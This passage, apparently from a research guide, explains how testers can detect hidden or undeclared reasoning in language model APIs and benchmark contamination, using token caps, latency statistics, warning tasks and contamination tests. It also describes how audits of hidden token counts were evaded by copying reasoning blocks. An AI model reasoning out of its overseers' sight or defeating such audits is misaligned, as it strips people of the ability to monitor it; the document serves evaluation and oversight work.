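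Hagendorff and Fabi also ran 500 addition problems with increasingly large numbers. Each problem included a result that was wrong by about 20%, and the model had to reply in English if the result was right and in another language otherwise. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4% and declined by only 5.9% as the numbers grew, while Qwen2.5-72B declined by 65.9%. GPT-4o mini averaged 85.8%, but only 39.9% on the main benchmark, and Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that it used a shortcut. The design allows at least two shortcuts. A model could avoid English every time, since the correct reply was again never in English, or it could notice the 20% error from a rough estimate.

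Whether a cap also limits hidden tokens depends on how the provider counts them, but it often does for reasoning that the provider declares. For example, Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the speed of model APIs, normally allows up to 65,536 output tokens but raises the limit to 128,000 for services that often reason for longer, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. On such an API, a model that reasoned under a ten-token cap would run out of tokens before it reached the answer, so a complete answer is good evidence that no declared reasoning of any length took place. Testers can confirm that the cap works this way by sending the same request to one of the provider's reasoning models and checking that the reply is empty.

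A token cap may not limit reasoning that the provider doesn't declare. The provider's own software enforces the cap, and a provider that ran an extra step without reporting it would have no reason to count that step towards the user's limit. The ten-token cap in Hagendorff and Fabi's benchmark therefore limits the visible reply and probably declared reasoning too. For undeclared reasoning, they relied on developers' descriptions of which models reason. They report neither token counts nor response times.

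### Setting aside replies that contain working

Some replies will still contain written reasoning steps. Including these replies in the score would give the model credit for written reasoning, but excluding them can inflate the score, because a model is more likely to write out its working when a question is hard.

Suppose a model gives bare answers to 60 questions out of 100, gets 45 of those right, and writes out steps for the other 40. Its score is 75% (45 out of 60) if the tester discards those 40 replies, and 45% if the tester counts them as failures. The model's real score without written reasoning could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the 40 it would have got right. It's best to report the number of discarded replies and both ends of this range. When the range is too wide to be useful, a yes-or-no format or prefilling will usually narrow it.

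This step removes only visible working, and it can miss some of that. A short phrase such as "Lennon's wife" contains the middle step of the "Imagine" question but doesn't look like an explanation.

### Logging the reported token counts

Most APIs return token counts with each reply. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from OpenAI's o4-mini with 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning tokens and 326 were the visible answer.

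The tester should log the total output tokens and the reasoning tokens reported for every call, and compare the total with the length of the visible reply. The reply "Yoko Ono" takes only a few tokens, so if the provider reports 40 output tokens and no reasoning tokens, something else must have used most of the 40. A difference of one or two tokens means little, because providers may count the marker that ends a reply, and the same text can split into tokens in more than one way.

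These counts show any reasoning that the provider measures, including when testing software has left a model's reasoning on without a warning. They cannot show tokens that the provider leaves out. Independent measurements often have the same weakness. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses the providers' counts where they exist and otherwise counts tokens in the returned text, which would miss hidden tokens.

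### Measuring the delay before the answer

Hidden tokens take time to generate whether or not the provider counts them, so time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer, is the only signal in this procedure that does not depend on the provider's own reports. According to *Mirage* (2026), this time is mostly spent waiting in a queue and processing the prompt. Hidden reasoning adds to the delay because the model has to finish reasoning before it starts the answer.

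If a model shows its reasoning, the first token to arrive belongs to the reasoning, so the tester should time the first token of the answer instead. If the reasoning is undeclared, the provider sends nothing until the answer begins, so the first token to arrive is also the first token of the answer. The simplest way to measure when it arrives is to cap the output at one token and time the whole response, as Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) did in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*.

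Suppose that a model writes 100 tokens a second. Sixty-four hidden tokens would then delay the answer by 0.64 seconds. To detect this, the tester compares two groups of requests, one that might trigger hidden reasoning and one that should not. If individual delays vary with a standard deviation of s seconds and the hidden tokens add D seconds, the number of requests needed in each group is roughly

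n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / D)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real delay. With s = 0.3 and D = 0.64, n comes to 3.4, so about 4 requests per group are enough on paper. In practice a tester would want more, since four measurements give a poor idea of how much the delays vary. Because n depends on the square of s / D, short pieces of hidden text are far harder to detect:

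| Hidden tokens | Added delay | Requests per group if s = 0.3 s | Requests per group if s = 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.64 s | 4 | 87 |
| 20 | 0.20 s | 36 | 882 |
| 5 | 0.05 s | 565 | about 14,100 |
| 3 | 0.03 s | about 1,570 | about 39,200 |

The last row applies to the "Imagine" question, because "John Lennon" is only two or three tokens long. Sending more than 3,000 requests in total is affordable when the answer is this short, but over that many requests, a small difference in server load between the two groups could easily create or hide a 0.03-second difference.

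The two values of s are realistic. The research group Epoch AI measured how time to first token grows with prompt length for four models with reasoning disabled. The spread was 0.23 seconds for GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.28 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1.48 for Claude Opus 5. The prompts were long, from about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, so the spread may differ for short questions. Epoch AI's figures come from a statistical model that gives little weight to unusually slow requests. The ordinary standard deviation in that model is about 1.4 times as large, so a tester who compared averages would need about twice as many requests as the table shows.

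### What disturbs the measurement

Queues are the main problem. They can add a second to a request but never shorten it, so delays have a long tail on the slow side and a few slow requests can shift an average. Testers can instead compare medians or whole distributions. Gu and colleagues compared distributions with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Epoch AI tried two statistical models in which part of the delay could only be positive, and both led to the same conclusions as its main model.

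Server load also changes during the day, so if a tester sends all the hard questions in the morning and all the easy ones in the evening, the comparison partly measures the time of day. Epoch AI sent its requests one after another over a single connection. It grouped them into blocks that each contained every prompt length in random order, and accounted for differences between blocks in the analysis. Gu and colleagues also randomised the order of their requests.

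Caching can also affect response times. Providers often keep the results of processing a prompt so that a later request with the same beginning starts faster. Gu and colleagues tested 17 API providers in September and October 2024, sending prompts of 5,000 random letters with 250 requests per group, and detected caching at eight of them. GPT-4o mini was among the affected models. If a tester sends an easy question for the second time and a hard one for the first, the easy question may get a faster response because of caching rather than because it required less reasoning.

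Epoch AI began every prompt with the same stored passage of about 2,050 tokens, followed by a new 16-digit number, so the server could reuse the opening passage but nothing after it. For 100,000-token prompts, this cut the typical timing deviation for Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.32 to 0.14 seconds. Epoch AI suspects that requests went to the same group of servers because they shared an opening, but could not confirm it.

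Distance adds delay too, so all requests should come from the same place. Gu and colleagues could also read a processing time from the response, often in an undocumented field, in more than half of the APIs they tested. Using that time avoids network noise but again relies on what the provider reports.

### Comparing hard and easy questions

The best comparison is between response times on hard and easy questions of equal length in tokens. An ordinary transformer does essentially the same amount of computation in one forward pass whether the question is "What is 2 + 2?" or an olympiad problem of the same length. If a model answers without reasoning first, both kinds of question should take equally long on average. If hard questions are consistently slower, the servers are probably doing more work on them. Hidden reasoning is an obvious explanation, but the provider might instead be sending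 hard questions to a larger model.

Before trusting a result of "no difference", the tester should check that the method can detect hidden reasoning. Some models accept both "none" and "low" as reasoning efforts. With these models, the tester can run the comparison at "low", where the token counts show how much reasoning took place, and see whether that reasoning can also be detected from the delay.

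The method has three limitations. First, it cannot detect hidden text that is the same length on every request, because such text delays easy and hard questions equally. Epoch AI's curves, extrapolated to a prompt of zero length, give a fixed delay of 0.65 seconds for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.47 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5. Network travel and routing probably account for most of this delay, but at 100 tokens a second the models could also generate 65 and 47 hidden tokens in that time, and the measurements cannot separate hidden tokens from network delay.

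Second, converting seconds to tokens requires assuming a generation speed. The tester can measure how fast the visible text arrives, but the provider could produce hidden text faster, for instance with a smaller helper model. If a test limits the extra delay to 0.05 seconds, the provider could generate at most 5 hidden tokens at 100 tokens a second, but 50 at 1,000 tokens a second.

Third, work done in parallel may add almost no delay. If a server runs five copies of a model at once and returns the majority answer, it only has to wait for the slowest copy. When each copy writes a one-word answer and all five run on the same machine, the added delay could be too small to measure. Timing is therefore better for detecting long sequential reasoning than repeated sampling, which would need other evidence.

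### Estimating a model's depth from its timing

Researchers have also used response times to estimate how many layers a model has, and so how many steps it can take before it answers.

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, describe a method called NightVision. In a standard transformer with long prompts, most of the processing time goes into comparing each token with the others, so the time to answer is roughly

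T ≈ β × L × S² × d + α

where L is the number of layers, S the length of the prompt, d the width of the model, and α a fixed delay. Ellis and colleagues first estimate d from the probabilities that the API reports for the tokens it returns. They then find α and β by timing open-weight models whose depth they know, and solve the equation for L.

In tests on 32 open-weight models, NightVision's estimate of the number of layers was off by an average of about 50% for models with at least three billion parameters, though the error was much smaller for some, such as 16% for Qwen2.5-7B. For smaller models, the error often exceeded 100%. With a 50% error, a model with 100 layers could be estimated to have 50 or 150. The timing takes only about 10 million tokens, but estimating the width takes hundreds of billions.

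Closed models would add further problems. One value of β suited most of the models, but the Qwen3.5 family needed a different one, and an outsider cannot find the right value for a model on unknown hardware. The formula also assumes that processing time grows with the square of the prompt length. Epoch AI found clear quadratic curves for the GPT-5.6 models, but Claude Sonnet 5's times grew almost linearly, which suggests that it relies less on comparing every token with every other. If so, NightVision would misjudge its depth. The squared term fell by 59% even between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the company changed the model's design, its depth or the way its servers run it.

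For now, timing can give a rough idea of a model's size, but it cannot show whether the model had enough layers to solve a particular problem in one pass. It also does not reveal hidden tokens, because α includes any fixed delay.

### Audits of hidden token counts

Customers who pay for reasoning tokens they cannot see have a related problem, because a dishonest provider could charge for more tokens than the model generated. Researchers have developed audits to detect such overcharging, and these might also detect reasoning that a provider does not declare.

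One such audit, PALACE, estimates how many hidden reasoning tokens an answer should have needed and flags the provider's figure if it is too far from that estimate. Wang and colleagues train a small language model on examples that contain a question, the full reasoning and the final answer. A separate classifier sorts each new question by subject, and a version of the small model tuned for that subject estimates the token count from the question and answer.

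Wang and colleagues count an estimate as correct if it is within 33% of the true number. Their version based on Qwen2.5-1.5B was correct for 88% of general questions, 64% of mathematics problems, 60% of medical questions and 58% of programming tasks. They could check these estimates because the reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs, both of which show their reasoning. To audit a closed model, they would need its provider to supply genuine examples.

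Passing such an audit does not show that the model generated the reported tokens, as *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues. PALACE checks whether the reported token count is plausible given the question and the answer, but the provider controls the answer. Adding the word "boxed" to the end of answers raised PALACE's estimates by an average of 82 tokens, and rewriting the answers in a longer style raised them by 30%. A provider that also tampered with the training examples could inflate the estimates by 247%.

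A second audit, CoIn, requires the provider to commit to its hidden reasoning in blocks of 256 tokens. An auditor then checks whether a sample of blocks is related in meaning to the answer. Hoque and colleagues passed this audit by repeatedly copying genuine blocks, which inflated the token count by an average of 1,469%. Adding a few tokens to each copy let them evade a check for identical blocks. They conclude that an audit cannot verify the count while the provider supplies the evidence, and recommend proofs based on cryptography or secure hardware, or having someone else repeat the computation.

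Undeclared reasoning is the reverse of overcharging, since the provider would report too few tokens instead of too many. The main objection still applies, because a report of zero reasoning tokens can be plausible and false, just as a report of 3,000 can. The audits are of little help. A provider that says it did no reasoning has no blocks to submit to CoIn. PALACE might predict that a problem needs 2,000 tokens when the provider reports none, but the same mismatch would appear if the model had solved the problem in its activations. PALACE is also too coarse for a test like the "Imagine" question, where the tester is worried about three tokens, because an error of 33% on 2,000 tokens is 660 tokens.

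In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether providers secretly make a model's visible answers longer. Their method cannot find hidden tokens because it assumes that users can see all the output and that the reported token counts are accurate, but its principle is useful here. They add an instruction that normally lengthens answers, and if the answers hardly grow, they suspect that the provider has already applied something similar. Seven of the 15 services they tested showed this pattern.

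A tester could check for hidden reasoning by asking the model to write out its steps and measuring how much its accuracy improves. If the model does just as well without written steps on problems that normally need them, it may already be writing those steps in hidden text.

### Using a warning task

A tester can regularly check for hidden reasoning with a warning task, which models solve easily when they can write out their reasoning but answer no better than chance when they can't. The tester mixes questions from this task in with the real ones, under the same no-reasoning condition. If the model suddenly does well on the warning questions, it has probably reasoned in hidden steps.

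For example, the prompt could list 16 numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box, and ask where someone would end up after starting at box 3 and following the numbers 20 times. This is trivial with written reasoning. If the lists are random, no model can have memorised the answers. If they are also built so that every box is equally likely to be the answer, a guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right, so a model that guesses on 100 such questions would get about 6 right and would very rarely reach 15.

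The tester first has to check that comparable models fail without written steps, preferably using open-weight models, where there can be no hidden text. Theory alone can't establish this, because a model could follow 20 links in five rounds instead of 20 sequential steps. It would work out where two links lead from every box, then four, eight and sixteen, and finally combine the results for 16 and 4. A model with 100 layers might have room for this if its training had produced the method.

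The task should also reveal even the smallest amount of hidden reasoning that would spoil the real test. A model with room for only three hidden tokens would probably still fail the 20-link question, but three tokens are enough to write "John Lennon". The tester therefore needs some warning questions that require only one written step. Questions that join two invented facts worked for GPT-4o, which Balesni and colleagues found to score at chance on them without written reasoning.

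A model may also succeed on a warning task because it has become better at latent reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", with no written reasoning allowed. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so testers cannot assume that the ability improves with each version. Success on a two-step question about real facts may therefore be weak evidence of hidden reasoning in a new model, even if the same question exposed it in an older one.

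How much a success should worry the tester depends on how likely each explanation was beforehand. Suppose that the tester puts the chance of undeclared reasoning at 5%, and that a model with hidden reasoning would pass the warning task 95% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that a model without hidden reasoning could now pass it, the probability of hidden reasoning after a success is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 33%

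So improved latent reasoning would still be the more likely explanation. If that 10% were 1%, the result would be about 83%. This is why testers need to try warning tasks on current open-weight models and replace each task as soon as those models start to succeed at it.

Failure on the warning questions is often more informative. If a model stays at chance on them but does well on the real questions in the same session, hidden reasoning becomes a less likely explanation for its success, provided the server treats both kinds of question alike. A model that decides when to reason might treat them differently, so the warning questions should resemble the real ones in length, wording and apparent difficulty. The tester can then also use the same requests to compare response times between the two kinds of question.

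## What unknown training can do to a capability score

Even if GPT-4o wrote nothing before "Yoko Ono", its answer may be poor evidence of latent reasoning, because the answer also depends on what the model learned in training. Training can change a score in four ways. The training data may include the test questions. Related facts may appear together in the data, so the model links the question straight to the answer. Post-training may have taught the model to solve that kind of problem by training it on another model's reasoning or on direct answers to similar problems. Training may also have removed an ability or taught the model not to show it.

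### Test questions in the training data

Popular test questions circulate widely on the web. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched several large text collections for them. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the paper classed 27.7% of its questions as contaminated in one collection, DCLM-baseline.

Only the developer can search a closed model's training data, but the model's replies sometimes reveal what was in it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 bugs from open-source Python projects. For each bug, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the correct fix and 15 turns to get another model to reproduce details from memory. The models tested were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One judge model rated the replies, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the details away.

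All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some bugs. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and the correct change, including the line numbers, from only the task's identifier. The published example for GPT-5.2 is less convincing because GPT-5's prompt to it included the fact that a function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and many programmers would write much the same two-line check given that information.

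OpenAI published examples but no count, so the audit doesn't show how much of the benchmark each model had memorised. The models may have learned the fixes from the projects' public code rather than from the benchmark. Either way, they knew answers that the test expected them to work out, and this sometimes affected the results. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered when the project had introduced that parameter.

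Training data can also contain a test question in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that differ in wording from a test question but teach the model how to solve it. They searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data, and found duplicates of 76% of the problems in the CodeForces programming benchmark and all of those in MBPP, a set of simpler programming tasks.

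Finding a question in the training data does not show how much its presence raised the score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect directly with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and nothing in it indicated which was correct. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so every task could be compared between a version that had seen its answer and one that had not.

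Training on data that repeated each answer 64 times raised accuracy by only 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a chance level of about 25%. The gain was largest for Gemma 4 31B on database queries and smallest for Mistral 7B on the same queries, but Mistral gained more than Gemma on Python tasks. A tester therefore cannot correct a contaminated score by subtracting a standard amount.

### Facts that appear together

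A model that has never seen the question may still link "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono, because many documents mention both. Balesni and colleagues warn that success on two-hop questions about the real world may depend on such documents. They controlled for some of these shortcuts when comparing frontier models on real-world questions, but still considered the scores inconclusive. In their experiments with invented facts, models could combine two new facts if both had appeared in the same training document, but not if they had appeared separately.

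A tester can look for a shortcut by changing the relationship in the question. If the tester asks for the father of the performer of "Imagine" and the model still answers "Yoko Ono", it is probably responding to the song's title. If it names Alfred Lennon, a shortcut is less likely, because his name appears near the title much less often. Less familiar facts make shortcuts less likely still, but the model is also less likely to know them, so it is more important to check each fact separately.

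### Training on reasoning or on direct answers

Developers can train a model on solutions written by a stronger one, a form of distillation. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes the voice model GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini as a "distilled reasoning model". Outsiders usually don't know which models were trained this way, or on what problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write step-by-step solutions to problems from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning questions about short stories, and used them to train Olmo 3 Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Training on solutions to half of the benchmark raised Olmo's accuracy by about 20 percentage points on that half and by a similar amount on the half it had not seen. Training on other texts on similar topics made almost no difference.

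Olmo learned from written reasoning, so this result does not show that it got better at answering without writing out its reasoning. There seems to be no published study of how much training on reasoning traces improves a model's direct answers. A developer could also train a model on questions followed immediately by their answers, which would reward it for computing the answers in its activations. Balesni and colleagues included direct answers for 450 of their 693 sets of invented facts, but the models still scored at chance on two-hop questions about the other 243. Training on direct answers may work better at a larger scale or with real facts, but it does not always produce the ability.

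### Training that removes or hides an ability

Training can also lower a score. If a developer filters a subject out of the training data, the model may never learn it. If post-training teaches the model to refuse questions about a subject or to answer them in a particular way, the model may keep the ability without showing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the company's capability results a lower bound, because further training, different prompts or longer runs might reveal more.

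*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) contains a clear example of a hidden ability. The study used prefilling to try to get several models to continue existing passages one token at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually responded as assistants instead, and produced the correct next token only about 1% of the time. Open-weight models got about 73% right in a similar set-up. The Claude models can surely predict ordinary English much better than 1% suggests, but their post-training had taught them to respond to a passage rather than continue it.

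The same problem can affect a no-reasoning condition. A model that has learned to write out its working may do badly partly because the format is unfamiliar, and the solved examples that testers usually include may not be enough to overcome a strong habit.

### Doubting an ability and doubting its origin

What a tester can still claim depends on how training affected the score:

| What training did | Effect on the score | Claim it puts in doubt | What the tester can still say |
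|---|---|---|---|
| Included the test questions | Usually too high | The model can work out the answers | It gives correct answers to these questions |
| Presented the facts together | Usually too high | The model combines two facts | It associates the question with the answer |
| Taught this kind of problem | High, but accurate | The ability comes from size or pretraining alone | The model can solve this kind of problem |
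| Hid an ability | Too low | The model cannot do the task | It does not do the task under these conditions |
| Removed an ability | Low, but accurate | Models of this size cannot do the task | This model cannot do it |

Unknown post-training, unlike contamination or shortcuts, doesn't undermine the claim that the model reasons. Suppose a model correctly answers new two-hop questions without written reasoning, and the tester has ruled out shortcuts. The model can combine two facts in its activations, even if its developer trained it on a million similar questions. But the tester can't conclude that the model gained this ability because it is larger than earlier models, or that pretraining was enough to produce it.

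If latent reasoning improves only as models get larger, researchers can plot scores against size to estimate when a model will be able to do a harder task. But if targeted training can produce the same improvement, a developer could cause a sudden jump without building a larger model. The rise from 6-minute to 40-minute mathematics problems in AISI's tests matters for oversight whatever caused it, but the cause affects what to expect from the next model.

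A trained ability may also be narrow. Spiesberger and colleagues call gains shallow generalisation when they extend to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Olmo's MuSR training did not improve its score on TrueDetective, another detective-story test. This comparison is weak because Olmo scored close to chance on TrueDetective. A tester who finds that a model can answer new two-hop questions about singers and their spouses should test other kinds of facts before claiming that it can do two-hop reasoning in general.

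### The order test

Several tests for contamination do not require access to the training data. The order test, from *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* by Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), uses the fixed order in which public benchmarks usually list their questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the benchmark should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders, whereas a model trained on the file may do so because it has memorised which question follows which.

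The tester joins all the questions into one long text and obtains the probability that the model assigns to it. The tester then shuffles the questions m times and does the same for each new order. If b of the shuffled orders are more likely than the published one, the p-value, meaning the chance of so extreme a result without contamination, is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, or 0.01, which occurs when the published order is more likely than every shuffled order. If four shuffled orders are more likely than the published one, p is 0.05. A p-value of 0.001 would need at least 999 shuffles.

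To avoid this limit, Oren and colleagues also divide the benchmark into sections and shuffle the questions within each one. They compare the published order of each section with the average of its shuffled orders, then use a t-test to check whether the published order is more likely overall. They tested both methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters after adding ten test sets to its training data. Both methods detected every set that appeared at least ten times. They found little evidence of contamination in four public models.

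The test can give a false alarm if the published order is not arbitrary, for instance if the benchmark groups its questions by topic. It can also miss contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the model saw them separately on different websites. So it can provide strong evidence that a model saw a benchmark file, but cannot show that a model never saw the questions.

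### Why the order test no longer works on most closed models

The order test needs the probability of text that the tester supplies. OpenAI's chat completion API returns probabilities only for tokens that the model generates, according to *Create chat completion* in its current documentation. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports the same limitation for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and no usable probabilities from the other closed models tested.

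Even probabilities for generated tokens are becoming harder to obtain. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what recent models return:

| Model | Probabilities for generated tokens | Most alternatives shown per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | No | None |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Only with some settings | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 20 |
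| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | No | None |
| All Claude models | No | None |

Gateways often do not provide token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 164 of the 710 model services reached through OpenRouter (23%) returned them.

In principle, a tester could reconstruct the probability of a text one token at a time, by sending the text so far and looking up the next token among the alternatives that the API returns. A benchmark with 500 questions of 100 tokens each would take 50,000 requests for one order of the questions, and 5 million for the published order and 99 shuffles. Some tokens would not be among the alternatives. A chat model would also usually begin a reply instead of continuing the list, so the probabilities would not measure how likely it finds the benchmark text. OpenAI also plans to shut down its remaining GPT-4o snapshots in the API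 on 14 January 2027.

### Tests that need only text

Lau and colleagues designed a contamination test that needs only the model's output. They ask the model to predict selected tokens in a document, first without context and then with extracts from similar documents in the same dataset. The extracts usually help if the document is unfamiliar, but they tend to make correct predictions wrong if the model has memorised it.

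The test uses 16 tokens from each of 100 documents, so it needs at most 3,200 requests. On 11 open-weight models with known training data, it averaged an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a dataset the model had seen scored higher than one it hadn't about 95% of the time. Post-training, which makes models less likely to recite text unprompted, barely affected most results. The largest drop was for OLMo 7B, from 0.91 to 0.86.

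The test worked much worse through commercial APIs. It was unreliable for the two Claude models because they did not continue the text. For two DeepSeek models and Kimi-k2.6, datasets that the models had probably seen scored close to new ones from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the new material on any of the five models, although it is so common online that at least some of them have probably seen it. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict such text well, so the extracts can change few of their predictions. The test also requires prefilling, which some providers no longer allow for newer models.

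Slot guessing is a simpler test in which the tester hides part of a question, such as a wrong option in a multiple-choice item, and asks the model to fill it in. Success suggests memorisation if the rest of the question gives no clue to the missing text. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used this test on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare newly generated problems with existing benchmarks. The researchers suspect that patterns in some of their new problems made the hidden option easier to guess, so a model can appear to have memorised even a new question.

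The clearest evidence that a model was trained on a benchmark is that it recites whole questions from it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested open base models, which have had no post-training as assistants, by giving them a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce other questions from the same benchmarks. It recited 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, and copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9%.

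When the researchers marked every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 91% to 17%. The lower average probably understates ERNIE's ability, because it could have solved some of those questions without reciting them.

This method is difficult to use on closed models, because their APIs usually offer only post-trained versions that stop at the end of an answer. Testers can instead ask directly for memorised details, as OpenAI did in its audit, but if the model doesn't recite them, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't seen the benchmark. Post-training may have discouraged recitation, and a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to repeat it.

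### Comparing published questions with new ones

A tester can also write new questions and compare the model's scores on the two sets. This needs nothing from the API except answers. Suppose that a model gets 80% of 500 published questions right and 72% of 500 new ones, so 400 and 360 correct answers. Overall it gets 76% right, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.76 × 0.24 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.027

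The difference of 0.08 is about 3.0 standard errors. If the model were equally likely to answer questions from either set correctly, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 3 times in 1,000. So the difference is probably not due to chance.

That does not show that contamination caused it. The new questions may simply be harder. Suppose that the model has seen none of the questions and always gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right. If 25% of the published questions are hard, its score is

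0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

If 45% of the new questions are hard, its score on them is

0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 50% = 72%

Difficulty alone can therefore produce the whole gap. It can also hide contamination if the new questions are easier. Singh adds that questions a model has seen may differ from others in format, popularity and the amount of related training material. Popularity is a particular problem for two-hop questions. If the published questions are about famous songs and the new ones are about obscure songs, the model may fail the new ones because it doesn't know the performers. The tester should therefore compare only questions for which the model knows both facts.

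The best way to make two sets equally hard is to write all 1,000 questions together, divide them at random, and publish only half. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which the standard error accounts for. This has to be planned before publication, and the unpublished half is useful only while it stays secret. Testing through an API sends the questions to the provider, so the tester has to know whether the provider might train on them.

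For an existing benchmark, the tester can give both sets to people or to models whose training ended before the questions were published. Suppose an older model of this kind scores 60% on the published set and 55% on the new one. Difficulty might explain five points of the original eight-point gap, leaving three that could reflect contamination. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of that remaining difference is about four points, so this would not be clear evidence of contamination. The models would probably miss many of the same questions, which would make the standard error smaller, but the extra difficulty might affect a weaker model differently.

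Two coding benchmarks show how hard it is to match difficulty. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the earlier benchmark DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Pairing each task with its own variant removes many differences between the sets, but the changes may have made the tasks harder even for a model that had never seen the originals.

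OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. A model may therefore score lower on Pro than on Verified because of faulty tasks, so the gap does not measure how much the model had memorised.

A model that has seen the answers to published questions can still have an advantage after the questions are reworded. In Singh's experiment, such models kept nearly all of their advantage when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points of it when Singh also changed the structure of the data or code. New questions therefore need different answers that the model cannot carry over from the old ones.

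Equal scores on the two sets do not rule out contamination either. Training Olmo on half of the MuSR questions raised its scores on both halves by about 20 percentage points, so comparing the halves would have shown almost no gap. A fresh-question comparison can detect memorised answers, but not training that helps with every question of the same kind.

### What developers state about training data

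OpenAI describes GPT-5.4's training data in broad terms. According to the model's system card, the data includes publicly available information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI filters the data for quality and to reduce personal information and harmful content. OpenAI also says it uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to think before they answer.

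This description doesn't name any datasets or mention removing benchmark questions. It also doesn't specify whether OpenAI trained the model on direct answers to reasoning problems. So a tester who finds that GPT-5.4 can answer two-hop questions without written reasoning can't tell from the card whether the ability came from pretraining or later training.

Some developers explain how they remove test questions, but their methods mostly look for matching text. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied Anthropic's published method for Claude Opus 4.5 to their semantic duplicates, it removed 0.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.04% of the MBPP duplicates. The method OpenAI described for GPT-4 did best on CodeForces, where it removed only 6.5%. A developer can therefore truthfully say it filtered out a benchmark even though many equivalent questions remain in the training data.

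Filtering can also fail on exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had filtered its data and reported ZebraLogic scores for the model. The team has since corrected the error, which outsiders could find only because the data was public.

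## Tests with invented facts and open-weight models

If a tester makes up the facts in a question, the model cannot have learned them in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They taught these facts to several models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, and then asked questions like "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" A model that answers correctly cannot be repeating an answer from pretraining or using an association it learned there between Russ and Showing as a shortcut.

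### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues generated 693 triplets, each made up of a person, that person's spouse and the city of the spouse's birth. For 450 of them, the training data contained both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with a sentence of reasoning. These examples gave the models a reason to learn how to join facts in general. For the other 243, the training data contained only the two single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They wrote each question and answer in 30 different ways, so that the models would learn the fact and not just one sentence. The total was

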